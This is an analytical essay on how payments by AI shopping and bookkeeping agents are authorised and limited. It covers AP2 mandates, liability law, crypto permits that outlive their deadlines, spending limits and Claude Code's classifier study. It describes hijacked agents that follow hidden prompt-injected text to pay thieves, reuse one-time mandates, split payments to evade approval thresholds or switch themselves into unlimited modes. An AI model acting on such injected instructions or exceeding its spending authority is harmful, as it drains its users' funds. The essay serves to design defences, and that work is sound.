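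Payment tokens mainly protect against theft of the card number. In ChatGPT Wallet, the card network issues a token after the user approves, and an AP2 credential provider must wait for a verified Payment Mandate before it releases one. The limits that the network attaches and enforces determine how tightly the token is bound to a particular payment. A token that works only at one shop but for any amount protects the buyer against outsiders but still lets that shop charge too much.

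### What the signed record proves

After an AP2 purchase, the two mandates and two receipts remain as evidence. In a dispute, anyone who has all four can recompute the hashes to check whether the documents belong together. The mandates record the items and prices the buyer signed for, so they will show if she approved the wrong sneakers. The receipts have no field for the amount charged, so if she signed for $199 and the processor charged $299, she would have to compare the Payment Mandate with her card statement to show it.

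A signature can't show what was on the screen or whether the buyer read it, so the specification goes too far in treating a successful check as evidence of what the user and each of the other parties saw. When the provider signs for its customers, the record shows only that the provider's system reported the buyer's consent.

The evidence may also be hard to get. AP2 does not cover storage and retrieval, and only the shopping agent and the merchant are expected to be able to supply the Checkout Mandate. A bank investigating a complaint about a merchant may therefore have to ask that merchant for the most important document.

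### Who bears the loss

AP2 supplies evidence, but the law and card-network rules determine who pays for a mistake. Under both, the first question is usually whether the account holder authorised the payment.

| Payment | Nobody with authority approved it | The customer approved the wrong payment |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer bank transfer | The bank refunds most or all of it if the customer reports it promptly | The customer usually bears the loss |
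| US credit card | The cardholder owes at most $50 | The cardholder can dispute goods that never arrived or weren't as agreed |
| US business bank transfer | It depends on the security procedure the two sides agreed | The business usually bears the loss |
| EU payment | The bank refunds it, less up to €50 in some cases | The customer usually bears the loss |

For US consumer accounts, Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiated without actual authority and that gave the consumer no benefit. After the theft of a card or login, the consumer is liable for at most $50 if she reports the theft within two business days of learning about it, and possibly more if she waits. A consumer who approves a transfer to a thief has authorised it, so this protection normally doesn't apply. If she approved $48 and the bank sent $480, the bank must correct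 the error, and an approval tied to the exact payment would be good evidence of the mistake.

Credit cards give the buyer more protection because she can also dispute what she received, normally within 60 days of the statement. She therefore has a fair chance of recovering her money if her agent chose a fake shop. If the agent chose a genuine but overpriced pair of sneakers and she approved the purchase, she may have to rely on the shop's return policy.

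The timber firm is in the weakest position. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the state law applied in the Missouri escrow case, treats an order as the firm's own if the firm authorised it, and the firm's bookkeeper authorised this one. The bank may generally rely on the account number unless it knows that the number and the name on the order belong to different people. The firm may still owe the supplier $4,800, although a court could take into account that the attacker got in through the supplier's email.

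A firm can limit its liability for payment errors by agreeing with its bank on a procedure for detecting them. If the firm follows the procedure and the bank skips a check that would have caught a duplicate payment or an inflated amount, Article 4A excuses the firm from paying for the error. A bank that agreed to compare each order with a signed approval would take on this risk, which may be why a small firm would struggle to get such a promise.

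In the European Union, PSD2 requires a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day unless it suspects the customer of fraud. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss after a theft, or all of it if she was grossly negligent. Under PSD2, a record that somebody used her credentials isn't necessarily enough to prove that she authorised the payment. The same presumably applies to a signed mandate.

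Customers get less help with payments they approved, but there are exceptions. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account before a transfer and warn the payer about a mismatch. A bank that fails to do this can be liable for the resulting loss. The United Kingdom has gone further by requiring banks, since October 2024, to reimburse many consumers and very small businesses that thieves tricked into approving a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 per claim.

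### Where the law on agents is unsettled

All of these rules assume that a person either made a payment or didn't. Suppose a US consumer gives an agent her bank login, and hidden text on a web page makes the agent pay a thief. She could argue that the thief initiated the transfer without any authority, using her software as a tool. The bank could answer that Regulation E generally doesn't protect a consumer from misuse by someone she gave her login to. But that exception refers to a person to whom she gave access, and a program isn't a person, though the company that runs it might be.

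Contract law doesn't settle this either. The federal E-SIGN Act allows software to form a binding contract if its action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. If an agent were hijacked, the two sides would dispute whether its actions were attributable to its user. European courts would similarly have to decide whether giving an agent one's banking credentials is gross negligence.

Separate approval avoids much of this uncertainty, though not always to the customer's benefit. If the bookkeeper signs an approval bound to the account ending in 9914, the firm can hardly claim that it never authorised that payment. Strong binding protects her if an agent changes the account afterwards, but if the account was wrong from the start, her approval is the bank's best evidence against her.

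She might instead blame the company that supplied the agent, because the agent read the hidden text and drafted the bad payment. The company's contract with the firm may limit what it owes, but courts have not yet established how far such limits hold for agents that spend money. If the company also signed the mandate under the trusted agent provider model, it would be defending itself with evidence it had signed with its own key.

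## When a signature permits more than the screen shows

Binding ensures that the signer signs exactly what the buyer approved. That is enough if she approved a payment, but some cryptocurrency signatures let someone else take the money later. Every field on the screen can be correct even when the signature allows much more than she intended.

*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, preprint, 18 November 2026) gives the example of a coffee subscription. A buyer tells her shopping agent to pay a merchant called Bean & Byte at most $25 by Friday, in the digital-dollar token USDC, on the Base blockchain. The agent asks her wallet to sign a request containing Bean & Byte's address, 25 USDC, the right token and network, and Friday's date. She can read every field and each one matches her instructions, so this isn't blind signing. But the request is a permit, which doesn't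 pay anyone.

### How a permit outlives its deadline

Many tokens have allowances. An allowance is an entry in the token's contract that lets a named spender take up to a set amount from the owner's account. Creating one originally took a transaction of its own, with a fee in ether. Lundfall (2020), in *ERC-2612*, proposed that the owner could sign a message instead, the permit, which anyone can submit for her. In the coffee example it works like this:

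1. Somebody submits the permit before Friday's deadline. The USDC contract checks the signature and records that Bean & Byte's address may spend 25 USDC of the buyer's money.
2. The deadline stops mattering. It limits only when someone can submit the permit, and the resulting allowance has no end date.
3. Whoever controls Bean & Byte's key calls a function named "transferFrom", giving the buyer's address, an amount and a recipient. The recipient can be any address.

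If Bean & Byte collects its $25 straight away, the allowance falls to zero and nothing is left to steal. But if the allowance stays unused, perhaps because the agent paid the shop some other way, a thief who steals the shop's key next month can send the 25 USDC to himself.

The date in a permit is easy to misread. In *ERC-8255*, a draft standard for expiring allowances, Salem (2026) asks wallets to distinguish a permit's deadline from the expiry of the allowance. Lundfall mentions two older tokens, Dai and Stake, that take permits in the same format. The date ends the allowance on Stake but not on Dai, so a wallet can't tell what the date means without knowing the token's code.

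Thieves already use permits to steal from people. *2025 crypto phishing losses fall 83% to $84 million*, by the security company Scam Sniffer, counts thefts through fake websites and reports that the year's largest, $6.5 million, used a permit. *Dissecting Payload-based Transaction Phishing on Ethereum* (2024) classified 6,414 of 13,877 successful permit transactions as phishing. Those thefts trick the victim about what she is signing or for whom, whereas the coffee buyer sees the right merchant and the right amount.

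### Everything the signature makes possible

You et al. propose judging a signature by everything that anyone holding it could do with it. They define the authority closure of a signed object σ, written Auth(σ), as the set of all sequences of token transfers out of the buyer's account that σ can enable, given the contracts already on the blockchain.

The buyer's terms, or mandate *M*, define a set too. The terms specify the network, the token, the allowed payees, a cap on the total, and a start and end time. The set ⟦*M*⟧ contains every sequence of transfers that respects them all. For the coffee subscription, one payment of 25 USDC to Bean & Byte on Thursday belongs to the set, and so do five payments of 5 USDC, or no payment. The signature is safe if

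Auth(σ) ⊆ ⟦*M*⟧

The signature must allow only sequences of transfers that the buyer approved. The coffee permit fails this requirement because it also allows a transfer of 25 USDC to a stranger next month.

The condition assumes that the agent, the merchant or any company that submits the payment may be dishonest or hacked, and may choose when and how often to use the signature. Including the merchant may seem too strict, since Bean & Byte is supposed to receive the $25 and can then spend it as it likes, so You et al. also tested a relaxed condition that lets an approved payee choose where the money goes. The permit fails this condition too, because its allowance never expires.

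### Three checks that miss the problem

The token's code lets the spender choose the recipient, and no field on the screen shows this. A wallet can't catch it by comparing the permit's fields with the buyer's terms, because they all match. An allow-list of trusted addresses doesn't help either, because Bean & Byte's address belongs on it.

Another check compares the payment with what the merchant asked for. In x402, a payment protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, a web server answers the agent's request with a price, a token, a network and an address to pay. The agent returns a signed payment. A company called a facilitator then compares the payment with the server's answer and submits the payment to the blockchain.

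This check is weak because the merchant writes the request. A dishonest merchant, or an attacker on its server, can ask for $250 or name a different address, and a payment that matches will pass because the facilitator never receives the buyer's terms. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) also found widespread breaches of security rules in deployed x402 systems, so even this narrower comparison may not be reliable.

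Before the user signs a transaction, many wallets simulate it on a copy of the blockchain and show how her balance would change. Simulating the coffee permit shows no change, because creating an allowance doesn't move money. Simulating the shop's collection shows 25 USDC going to Bean & Byte, as the buyer wanted. Neither simulation shows what would happen if a thief used the allowance next month. A simulation tests one sequence of transfers, but the signature is safe only if every sequence it permits is acceptable.

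Even that one sequence may turn out differently in practice. *WalletProbe* (2025) examined ten wallet extensions that include simulators and found that, in all of them, an attacker can get another transaction in first and make the result differ from the simulator's prediction.

### Name, cap, expire

You and colleagues prove a theorem about which signatures can be safe. Suppose the buyer has set a list of payees, a cap and an end date, and has more money in her account than the cap. A signed object that can move her tokens is then safe only if it meets three conditions:

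- Signed fields, or contract code that the wallet trusts, fix who receives the money.
- Signed fields limit the total.
- Transfers can happen only within the buyer's time window.

The proof removes each condition in turn. If nothing fixes the recipient, a thief can name himself as the recipient. If nothing limits the total, he can keep taking money, and if there is no time limit, he can wait until the buyer's terms have expired. Some common types of signature fail no matter what values the agent fills in.

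| What the wallet signs | Fixes the recipient | Expires | Can be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token approval or permit | No | No | No |
| Permit2 allowance | No | Yes | No |
| Permit2 one-time transfer | No | Yes | No |
| Permit2 one-time transfer through a trusted x402 contract | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ERC-3009 transfer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ERC-7710 delegation | If its limits do | If its limits do | Yes, with limits on recipient, total and time |
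| Ordinary transfer that the agent holds | Yes | No | No |

For the coffee, the wallet could sign a transfer under Ethereum's *ERC-3009* standard, which USDC supports. The signature covers the recipient, the amount, the earliest and latest times the transfer can be made, and a nonce. The token contract rejects a transfer submitted after the deadline.

Permit2 is a shared contract that moves tokens on signed instructions, after the owner has given it a general approval. That approval is an exception to the first row of the table, because Permit2 can't use it without a further signature from the owner. In a plain one-time transfer, the spender named in the signed data still chooses the recipient. The x402 version adds the recipient to the signed data and names a settlement contract that pays only that recipient. A look-alike contract could accept the same data and ignore the recipient, so the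 wallet has to check the contract's code as well as the data format.

A delegation lets somebody else operate the user's account within stated limits. Even if those limits fix the recipient, a delegation that allows the "approve" function lets that recipient get an allowance and send the money anywhere. You et al. note that x402's specification nevertheless verifies delegations "entirely through simulation".

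Two signatures that are each safe on their own can also be unsafe together. If a 25 USDC payment seems to fail and the agent asks for a second signature, the merchant may hold two valid authorisations, and the buyer could pay 50 USDC.

### Signed transactions that wait

If the wallet signs an ordinary token transfer and hands it to the agent to broadcast, the agent or anyone who copies the signed transaction can broadcast it later. Because Ethereum transactions have no deadline, the buyer might cancel her subscription on Saturday and still pay for it in June, unless she remembers the old transaction and first uses its number (nonce) for another one.

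A stored signature that transfers control of an entire system can do far more damage than a late $25 payment to a coffee shop. On 1 April 2026, thieves took about $285 million from Drift, a trading and lending service on Solana. No AI agent was involved. *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), an analysis by the security company BlockSec from two days later, reconstructs the theft from public records.

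A Solana feature called a durable nonce keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely instead of the usual minute or two. Drift required two of five council members to sign any administrative change. BlockSec infers that attackers had misled two members into signing by 23 March. On 27 March, Drift changed the council's membership, which invalidated those signatures, but the attackers apparently had new ones by 30 March. On 1 April, they submitted two stored transactions and took over Drift's administration. They then emptied its accounts in about 12 minutes.

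Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (2026) describes the council approving transactions that ran weeks later. But the signatures that finally worked were at most five days old when used, according to BlockSec's dates. The members could not simply withdraw their signatures, because only whoever controlled the nonce could cancel them.

### Testing the checks

You et al. wrote a checker called Closure, about 230 lines of code, which applies their condition before the wallet signs. It reads the data to be signed and the rules of the contract that will use that data, then works out the network, the token, the possible recipients, the largest possible total, and the first and last moments when money could move. Closure rejects the coffee permit both because it allows payment to anyone and because it never expires.

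To test it, they generated 2,130 signed objects, some correct and some faulty. They ran 62,979 attack programs against them on a private test blockchain, mostly using the published code of the real contracts. Each program had up to eight steps, such as submitting a permit early, spending the allowance late or trying to use a signature twice. An object counted as a violation if any program moved money outside the buyer's terms. There were 1,680 violations, and the other 450 objects passed.

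| Check | Violations that passed |
|---|---|
| Fields match the buyer's terms | 570 of 1,680 |
| Fields match and the date shown is within the terms | 295 of 1,680 |
| Address allow-list, with amount, token and network checks | 646 of 1,680 |
| Simulation | 840 of 1,680 |
| Simulation, plus a search for leftover allowances | 630 of 1,680 |
| x402 check against an honest request | 120 of 780 |
| x402 check against a request the merchant wrote to fit | 690 of 780 |
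| Closure | 0 of 1,680 |

You et al. treat 265 objects as their core finding because these passed both the field-and-expiry check and the allow-list. Ninety of them resemble the coffee permit, with correct fields and a recipient the spender can choose. One was a permit for 285.09 USDC under terms that expired after about two days. An attack program moved the money to the attacker 30 days after that.

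The other 175 were mostly less alarming. Ninety could result in early payment, and 55 missed a limit by a tiny amount, such as a second or a millionth of a dollar. The remaining 30 were pairs of signatures for the same payment, which give a buyer good reason to worry about paying twice.

The amount on the screen can also be a poor guide to the possible loss. If a decimal error makes the amount a trillion times too large, an exact transfer fails because the buyer doesn't have that much, but an allowance lets a thief take her whole balance of that token.

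### How far to trust a perfect score

Closure also accepted all 450 harmless objects, so it classified every object correctly. That result deserves some suspicion, because the same researchers wrote the checker and the main library of attacks. They therefore tested a sample of 71 objects with a separate program that invents its own sequences of actions. The program found violations in 49 of the 56 bad objects and in none that Closure had accepted. It missed the other seven, so failing to break a signature doesn't show that the signature is safe.

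The researchers also report that Closure and the attack tests disagreed several times during development. Each time, they traced the fault to the tests and corrected them. These corrections may well have been right, but they partly account for the perfect agreement. The proof is a better reason for confidence, as far as its assumptions hold.

The claim about permits doesn't depend on Closure. Lundfall's and Salem's standards both define the deadline as a limit on when a permit can be submitted. A companion study, *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), tested 300 permits on a local copy of the USDC code in use on Base, and all 300 still allowed a withdrawal after the buyer's window had closed.

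Neither study measures how often agents ask for unsafe signatures, because the researchers generated the objects and chose the faults themselves. The x402 and AP2 payment methods they list don't use a permit like the one in the coffee example, since the only permits among them name Permit2 as the spender. A hijacked agent could still ask for a permit like the coffee one, and a wallet that checks only the fields would sign it.

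The proof assumes that the contracts on Closure's trusted list behave as their code specifies. It also assumes that an ordinary transfer executes as soon as the wallet broadcasts it, although a real one can wait in a queue. You et al. recommend that wallets refuse ordinary transfers when the buyer has set a deadline. Their analysis doesn't cover stolen keys, card payments, or most allowances the buyer granted earlier.

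### The right payee but the wrong order

A signature can specify the payee, a maximum amount and an expiry time without specifying which order it pays for. The companion study sampled 26,653 USDC payments made with ERC-3009 signatures on Base between May and November 2026. In 98.7% of them, anyone who obtained the signature could have submitted the payment. They couldn't have redirected the money, but they could have delayed the payment until shortly before it expired or, if the merchant checked only the payee and the amount, presented it as payment for a different order at the same price. The median payment was about half a cent, so most of these mix-ups would have cost very little.

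Replacing the random nonce with a hash of the order's terms prevents the substitution, because the merchant can recompute the hash and compare it with the nonce. Restricting who may submit the payment is harder. If a facilitator submits it and the merchant has an ordinary account, the buyer has to pay an intermediate contract that checks the terms and forwards the money.

This makes the approval screen less informative. When You et al. tried such a payment in MetaMask, the recipient field showed the intermediate contract's address, and the merchant's address didn't appear. Changing the order altered only the nonce, a long string of digits. A buyer who compared the fields with her instructions might reject the safer payment and accept the coffee permit.

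### Giving the signer the buyer's terms

A signer that receives only a transaction can't tell whether the buyer wanted it, so it also needs the buyer's terms in a form that software can compare: the merchant's addresses, the token and network, the cap in the token's smallest unit, and the start and end times. The approval surface should send these terms directly to the signer, because a hijacked agent could write terms to suit its own transaction. Someone also has to maintain the directory that matches merchant names, such as "Bean & Byte", to addresses. If a thief gets his address listed there as the merchant's, every later check will pass.

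A signer that has both the terms and the transaction can work out what the signature permits and compare that with the terms. You et al. suggest describing the coffee permit as "anyone holding this can send up to 25 USDC to any address, forever". Refusing to sign the permit would be safer, since no change to its fields can fix it. The signer can tell the agent that the recipient and the time limit are the problem, and the agent can propose an ERC-3009 transfer instead.

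The researchers tried this with x402's reference software on a test network, where the buyer had authorised up to 25 USDC to one shop. Closure allowed a payment of 25 USDC to that shop. It refused 25 USDC to another payee and 26 USDC to the approved shop, both times before the wallet had signed anything.

The signer should also refuse anything it can't interpret, such as a contract it doesn't know. This will block some legitimate payments, but the agent can usually try another payment method. In a test without its list of trusted settlement contracts, Closure rejected 150 of the 450 harmless objects, so somebody has to keep the list up to date.

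## Payments made under limits set in advance

A buyer doesn't have to approve every payment if the signer can compare payments with her terms. She can approve the terms once, and code can check each later proposal against them. This permission, given in advance for payments within set limits, is called standing authority. When the buyer approves each payment herself, an attacker who hijacks the agent has to get a bad proposal past her. Under standing authority, any proposal inside the limits goes through, so the limits determine how much the attacker can take.

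Suppose the timber firm's bookkeeper is tired of approving every small bill. On the approval surface she signs a rule that lets the agent pay accounts on the supplier list, up to $1,000 per payment and $2,000 in any 30 days, until the end of June. After that, a payment goes like this:

1. The agent submits a proposal, as before.
2. Code at the signer compares the account, amount, currency and date with the rule, and adds the amount to what the agent has already spent.
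3. If the proposal passes every check, the signer pays it. If it fails one, the proposal goes to the bookkeeper, who sees which limit it broke.

The code must be deterministic, so that the same proposal, rule and running total always produce the same result. If a language model did the checking, an injected instruction might cause it to make an exception.

The forged timber invoice fails this check because $4,800 is over the limit and the account ending in 9914 isn't on the list. Code is better than a person at comparing account numbers because it compares every digit. But if the rule listed suppliers by name instead of by account, the invoice would pass the payee check.

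### The usual limits and who enforces them

| Limit | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Payee list | Payments to strangers | Overpaying a listed payee, or a false entry on the list |
| Amount per payment | One large theft | Many small ones |
| Overall total | Small thefts that add up | Theft up to the total |
| Total per day or week | Spending everything in one burst | A fresh allowance each period |
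| Expiry | Use of a forgotten permission | Anything before the date |
| Revocation | Further payments once somebody notices | Payments made before then |

The protection a limit provides depends on the system that enforces it. Wallet software can check a payment before signing it, but an attacker who controls that software can skip the check. Secure hardware can keep the limit and the signing key in one tamper-resistant module, so a hacked server can't get a signature for a payment that exceeds the limit. The server might still give the module false information, such as a wrong exchange rate.

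A card issuer checks each charge before approving it, whichever shop the agent uses. It usually sees the merchant, the amount and the country, but not what the agent bought.

A blockchain contract can enforce the limit, so that the network rejects a transfer above it even if an attacker has taken over the wallet company. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues describe several ways to do this in a survey of blockchain payments between agents. A token allowance caps the amount a spender can take. A smart-contract wallet, which runs the owner's checks before a payment executes, can also apply rate limits and running totals. A dollar limit on ether needs a price source that the attacker can't influence, because the contract can't determine ether's dollar value on its own.

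### The most a thief can take

An agent with a limit of $100 per payment can still spend $48,000 in eight hours, while its owner is asleep, by making 480 payments at one a minute. A limit of $500 a day on a permission that expires after seven days caps the loss at $3,500, however many payments the agent makes. If the owner notices the theft on the second day and revokes the permission, the thief gets at most $1,000.

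These figures depend on how the software defines a day. If the total resets at midnight, a seven-day permission that starts at noon covers parts of eight dates, so the thief can take $4,000. He can also take $1,000 within a few minutes, half just before midnight and half just after. A rolling limit prevents both because it counts the payments made in the previous 24 hours each time a new one is requested. If a daily limit has no expiry date or overall cap, only the account balance limits the total loss.

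An attacker can evade an approval threshold by splitting a payment into smaller ones. Suppose a fake letter about a supplier's new bank details has put the attacker's account on the firm's supplier list. The firm requires approval only for payments above $1,000, so a hijacked agent sends $4,800 as five payments of $960.

| Payment | With the $1,000 threshold only | With a limit of $2,000 in any 30 days as well |
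|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paid | Paid, total $960 |
| 2 | Paid | Paid, total $1,920 |
| 3 | Paid | Needs approval, since the total would be $2,880 |
| 4 | Paid | Needs approval |
| 5 | Paid | Needs approval |
| Loss without approval | $4,800 | $1,920 |

The cumulative limit has to cover all the agent's spending. If it applies to each supplier separately, the attacker can spread the money over several listed accounts. If each of the firm's five agents has its own $2,000 limit, the firm's real limit is $10,000. A one-day window would catch five payments made in an afternoon but miss one payment a day for five days.

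The signer can exceed the limit if it checks two proposals before recording either. Suppose the total stands at $960, the limit leaves room for only one more $960 payment, and two $960 proposals arrive together. Both pass the check, and the signer makes both payments. The signer therefore has to check the total and reserve the amount in a single step, then release the reservation if the payment fails.

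### Buying while the buyer is away

The Agent Payments Protocol has a mode for purchases that nobody wants to wait up for. One of the examples in AP2's documentation is to buy two concert tickets as soon as they become available, for no more than $1,000. AP2's *Agent Authorization* distinguishes a closed mandate, which covers one specific transaction, from an open mandate, which covers any transaction that meets its constraints. With the buyer absent, the purchase works like this:

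1. The agent tells the buyer what it thinks she wants and drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate.
2. The Trusted Surface shows her the constraints, confirms who she is and signs both mandates. Each one includes the agent's public key.
3. She leaves. The agent later finds the tickets and gets a signed checkout from the merchant.
4. The agent drafts closed mandates for that checkout and signs them with its own private key. Each contains a hash of the open mandate it relies on.
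5. The credential provider checks the open and closed Payment Mandates before releasing a payment token. The merchant does the same with the Checkout Mandates before completing the order.

In this mode, the agent can complete purchases within the constraints by signing them itself. Putting the agent's public key in the open mandate stops a thief who copies the mandate without getting the private key, but not an attacker who hijacks the agent and uses the key through it.

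A mandate's constraints can specify merchants, acceptable items and quantities, cards, an amount range, dates, a number of repeat payments and a total budget. AP2 requires anyone checking a mandate to reject a constraint they don't recognise. The checker can also return an error that brings the buyer back to approve the purchase herself, and a merchant can do this if the order is too vague to fill.

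In the documentation's sneaker example, the buyer allows one pair from one merchant for up to $200, and the permission lasts an hour. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish. An hour may be enough for tickets that go on sale at a known time, but an instruction to buy shoes when the price drops below $100 may have to stay open for months.

AP2's verification steps don't include checking whether the buyer has cancelled a mandate, and the shopping agent's own software mainly manages active mandates. A hijacked agent could therefore keep using a cancelled mandate until it expires, so a long expiry increases the risk.

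Developers can also get the limits wrong. AP2 defines the maximum payment in cents, yet one of its examples is 100.50. It doesn't state a unit for the budget, and the example there is 1000.00. If software read the sneaker limit, stored as 20000, in dollars instead of cents, it would allow a purchase of $20,000 rather than $200.

Dates pose a similar problem because a closed mandate may omit its payment date. If a checker skipped the date test in that case, a hijacked agent could get around a date limit by leaving the date out. FARIGATE's *What your agent platform must present for the gate to verify*, documentation for a commercial mandate checker, describes testing today's date when the payment date is missing. FARIGATE calls this stricter than AP2's reference software.

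### Who stops a second purchase

The sneaker mandate is for one pair, but a hijacked agent might try to reuse it. Each order would contain one pair at $199 and so satisfy every constraint. At one order a minute, the agent could buy 60 pairs for $11,940 before the hour was up. A genuine shop would probably take most of them back, but the money would be much harder to recover if the permitted item were a gift card.

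The AP2 specification forbids the shopping agent from presenting an open mandate again unless it has received a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. This rule relies on the agent to comply, but the same specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, and a hijacked agent could ignore the rule.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* covers the attack under the heading "Double Spend". It makes the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent responsible for preventing the attack. That portion is the language model, which is the part that prompt injection takes over. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors "MAY" reject overlapping mandates, so AP2 allows them to enforce single use but doesn't require it.

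The wording may be a mistake. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests having deterministic code check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. That would work if the model couldn't access the key or change the code. But a credential provider can't tell from the signature whether such code exists, so the provider should keep its own count.

Whoever checks a budget or repeat-payment constraint must keep track of earlier payments. The sneaker example has neither constraint. Even where a buyer sets a budget, the checker needs a running total to enforce it, and FARIGATE lists only merchants, payees, amounts and dates as checked. Another company offers an add-on to fill this gap, Cycles, which it claims prevents "open-mandate overuse".

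Checking whether a mandate has already been used takes little time. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, which predates version 0.2, researchers at eBay simulated a checker that records each mandate's nonce on first use and rejects it afterwards. It stopped every replay they tried. A baseline that checked only signatures and expiry stopped none, but that was inevitable because they had built it without a replay check, and it doesn't show how real payment companies behave. The more useful result is the delay, which was about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second.

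The checker would have to record the hash of each open mandate and count the purchases made under it. Recording nonces would not be enough, because a hijacked agent can sign a new closed mandate with a new nonce for each purchase.

### Ledger, MetaMask and Wirex

Three companies limit agents' payments in different ways. Ledger puts the limits in secure hardware, and MetaMask puts them in its wallet service. Wirex, a payments company, gives the agent its own accounts through a product called Navoka, which The Paypers reports is available by invitation only.

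| Product | Who checks the limits | What the limits cover | Payments outside them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger Enterprise | Hardware security module | Amount, counterparty, asset, time of day and other conditions | A person approves on a Ledger device |
| MetaMask, Guard Mode | MetaMask's wallet service | Networks, addresses, recipients and a rolling 24-hour total | The user approves by phone or email |
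| MetaMask, Beast Mode | MetaMask's wallet service | Signs of fraud only | The user approves by phone or email |
| Wirex Navoka | Wirex | Merchants, countries, amounts and daily caps | The payment waits for the user |

Ledger's enterprise module signs anything that satisfies the policy, so the slogan "agents propose, humans sign" is stricter than the company's design. When Ledger published its essay, though, customers had to request early access to policies for agents.

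MetaMask's Beast Mode has no spending limit below the wallet's balance. A fraud scan may catch a transfer to a known thief's address but miss one to a thief's new address. MetaMask offers cover of up to $10,000 a month for losses on eligible transactions that its checks marked as safe.

MetaMask's Guard Mode requires approval to raise the 24-hour limit. A user switches between Guard Mode and Beast Mode by running the setup command again with a different option, and MetaMask doesn't list that switch among the actions that need approval. The agent uses the same command-line program. If it could switch to Beast Mode without approval, requiring approval to raise the limit would protect very little.

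Navoka's agent has its own bank account number, debit card and digital-dollar and digital-euro wallets. Funding an agent's account separately limits the possible loss to the balance, even if every rule fails, provided there is no overdraft. The Paypers also reports that money moves instantly between the agent's accounts and the user's. If the agent can start those transfers, it could spend the user's whole balance, so the user needs to approve each top-up or cap them.

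Wirex checks the merchant and country rules each time the agent uses the card. Bank transfers and cryptocurrency payments don't go through card authorisation, so they need their own limits. The agent can't change the rules, and a kill switch lets the user freeze the card and disconnect any linked assistant.

A small firm can copy the most useful part of this without buying anything new by opening a second bank account, keeping $500 in it and giving the agent access to that account only.

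### Whether every purchase needs approval

*Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) reports on Visa's plan to let ChatGPT buy things with a linked card. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, gave the example of a customer who asks for wireless headphones under $150 and leaves the purchase to the agent. Visa expects people to approve most purchases at first, but argues that approving every purchase won't last. "Now, imagine you do that a thousand times," Forestell said, describing how the agent would then offer to stop asking for approval.

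Visa has an interest in more card payments, but the arithmetic supports Forestell. A thousand approvals at 20 seconds each take more than five and a half hours. At the half-cent median of the Base payments, a thousand purchases cost around $5, which is too little to justify that much time.

Limits set in advance cap the loss from a payment but don't ensure that the payment is right. An agent misled by a shop's product page can buy a $149 pair of headphones when a $60 pair would have done, and the payment will pass every check. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of problem "misuse under valid authorization" and count it among the main unsolved ones. Forestell seems to expect it. He told Ortutay and Sweet that the harder disputes will be those where the customer's intent and the merchant's processing were both fine but something went wrong in between. Visa is changing the data it collects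 with each payment to deal with such disputes.

Five months after that announcement, OpenAI released ChatGPT Wallet, which still asks for approval of every purchase. This is consistent with Visa's forecast about the early stage, but it doesn't show what people will want after they have made many purchases this way.

Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Take an account holding $100,000, with the earlier values of a 10% chance that an attacker hijacks the agent in a year and a 5% chance that the approver passes a bad proposal. If she approves everything, a thief who asks for the whole balance succeeds 5% of the time, and the expected loss is 0.10 × 0.05 × $100,000, or $500 a year. If the agent also has $3,500 of standing authority, the thief takes that for certain and then asks for the rest:

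0.10 × ($3,500 + 0.05 × $96,500) = $832.50

But suppose the approver sees ten requests a month instead of two hundred, and the extra attention cuts her error rate to 1%. The expected loss drops to about $447, which is lower than when she approved everything. Standing authority can therefore make a firm safer overall, but only if the approver makes better decisions when she sees fewer requests. If the firm refuses payments outside the limits instead of passing them to a person, the expected loss falls to $350, but the firm has to make its large payments some other way.

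### Changing the limits

Approving a higher limit amounts to approving every payment it allows. If the bookkeeper raises a daily limit from $500 to $5,000 with seven days left, a thief could take up to 7 × $4,500, or $31,500, more than before. She should need at least the approval the firm requires for a single payment of $31,500, even though the change itself moves no money.

In the Drift theft, the attackers obtained signatures for a change of control instead of a payment, and then emptied the accounts.

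Adding a payee, extending an expiry date, switching off the fraud scan or connecting another agent can let more money out, just as raising a limit does. A firm can require a second person and a separate device for these changes, and it can delay them for a day while the signer notifies everyone who can cancel them. The approval screen should show the most money that could be paid out after the change, because people are more likely to approve "$5,000 a day until Friday" without careful thought than "up to $35,000".

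The agent may propose a higher limit, but it should have no way to apply one. A proposal that arrives just after the signer has refused a payment deserves suspicion, because a hijacked agent would benefit most from a higher limit then.

One person should be able to lower a limit or revoke a permission within seconds. Revoking a permission by mistake usually causes a late payment at worst, whereas an agent spending $100 a minute costs the firm $6,000 for every hour the firm waits for a second signature.

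## How well the approver catches a bad payment

When a proposal breaks one of the limits, the bookkeeper decides whether to approve it, so the safety of the money depends on her catching the bad ones. The probability model used an invented figure of 5% for the share of bad proposals she approves. In experiments, people checking commands, account numbers and wallet requests missed between about 20% and 86% of the bad ones.

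### One dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In auto mode, an AI model called a classifier decides instead which actions to allow and which to block. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two approaches. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

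| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for the testers. Anthropic published the figures 143, 937, 800 and 6. The other entries follow by subtraction, and the figures are consistent with one another.

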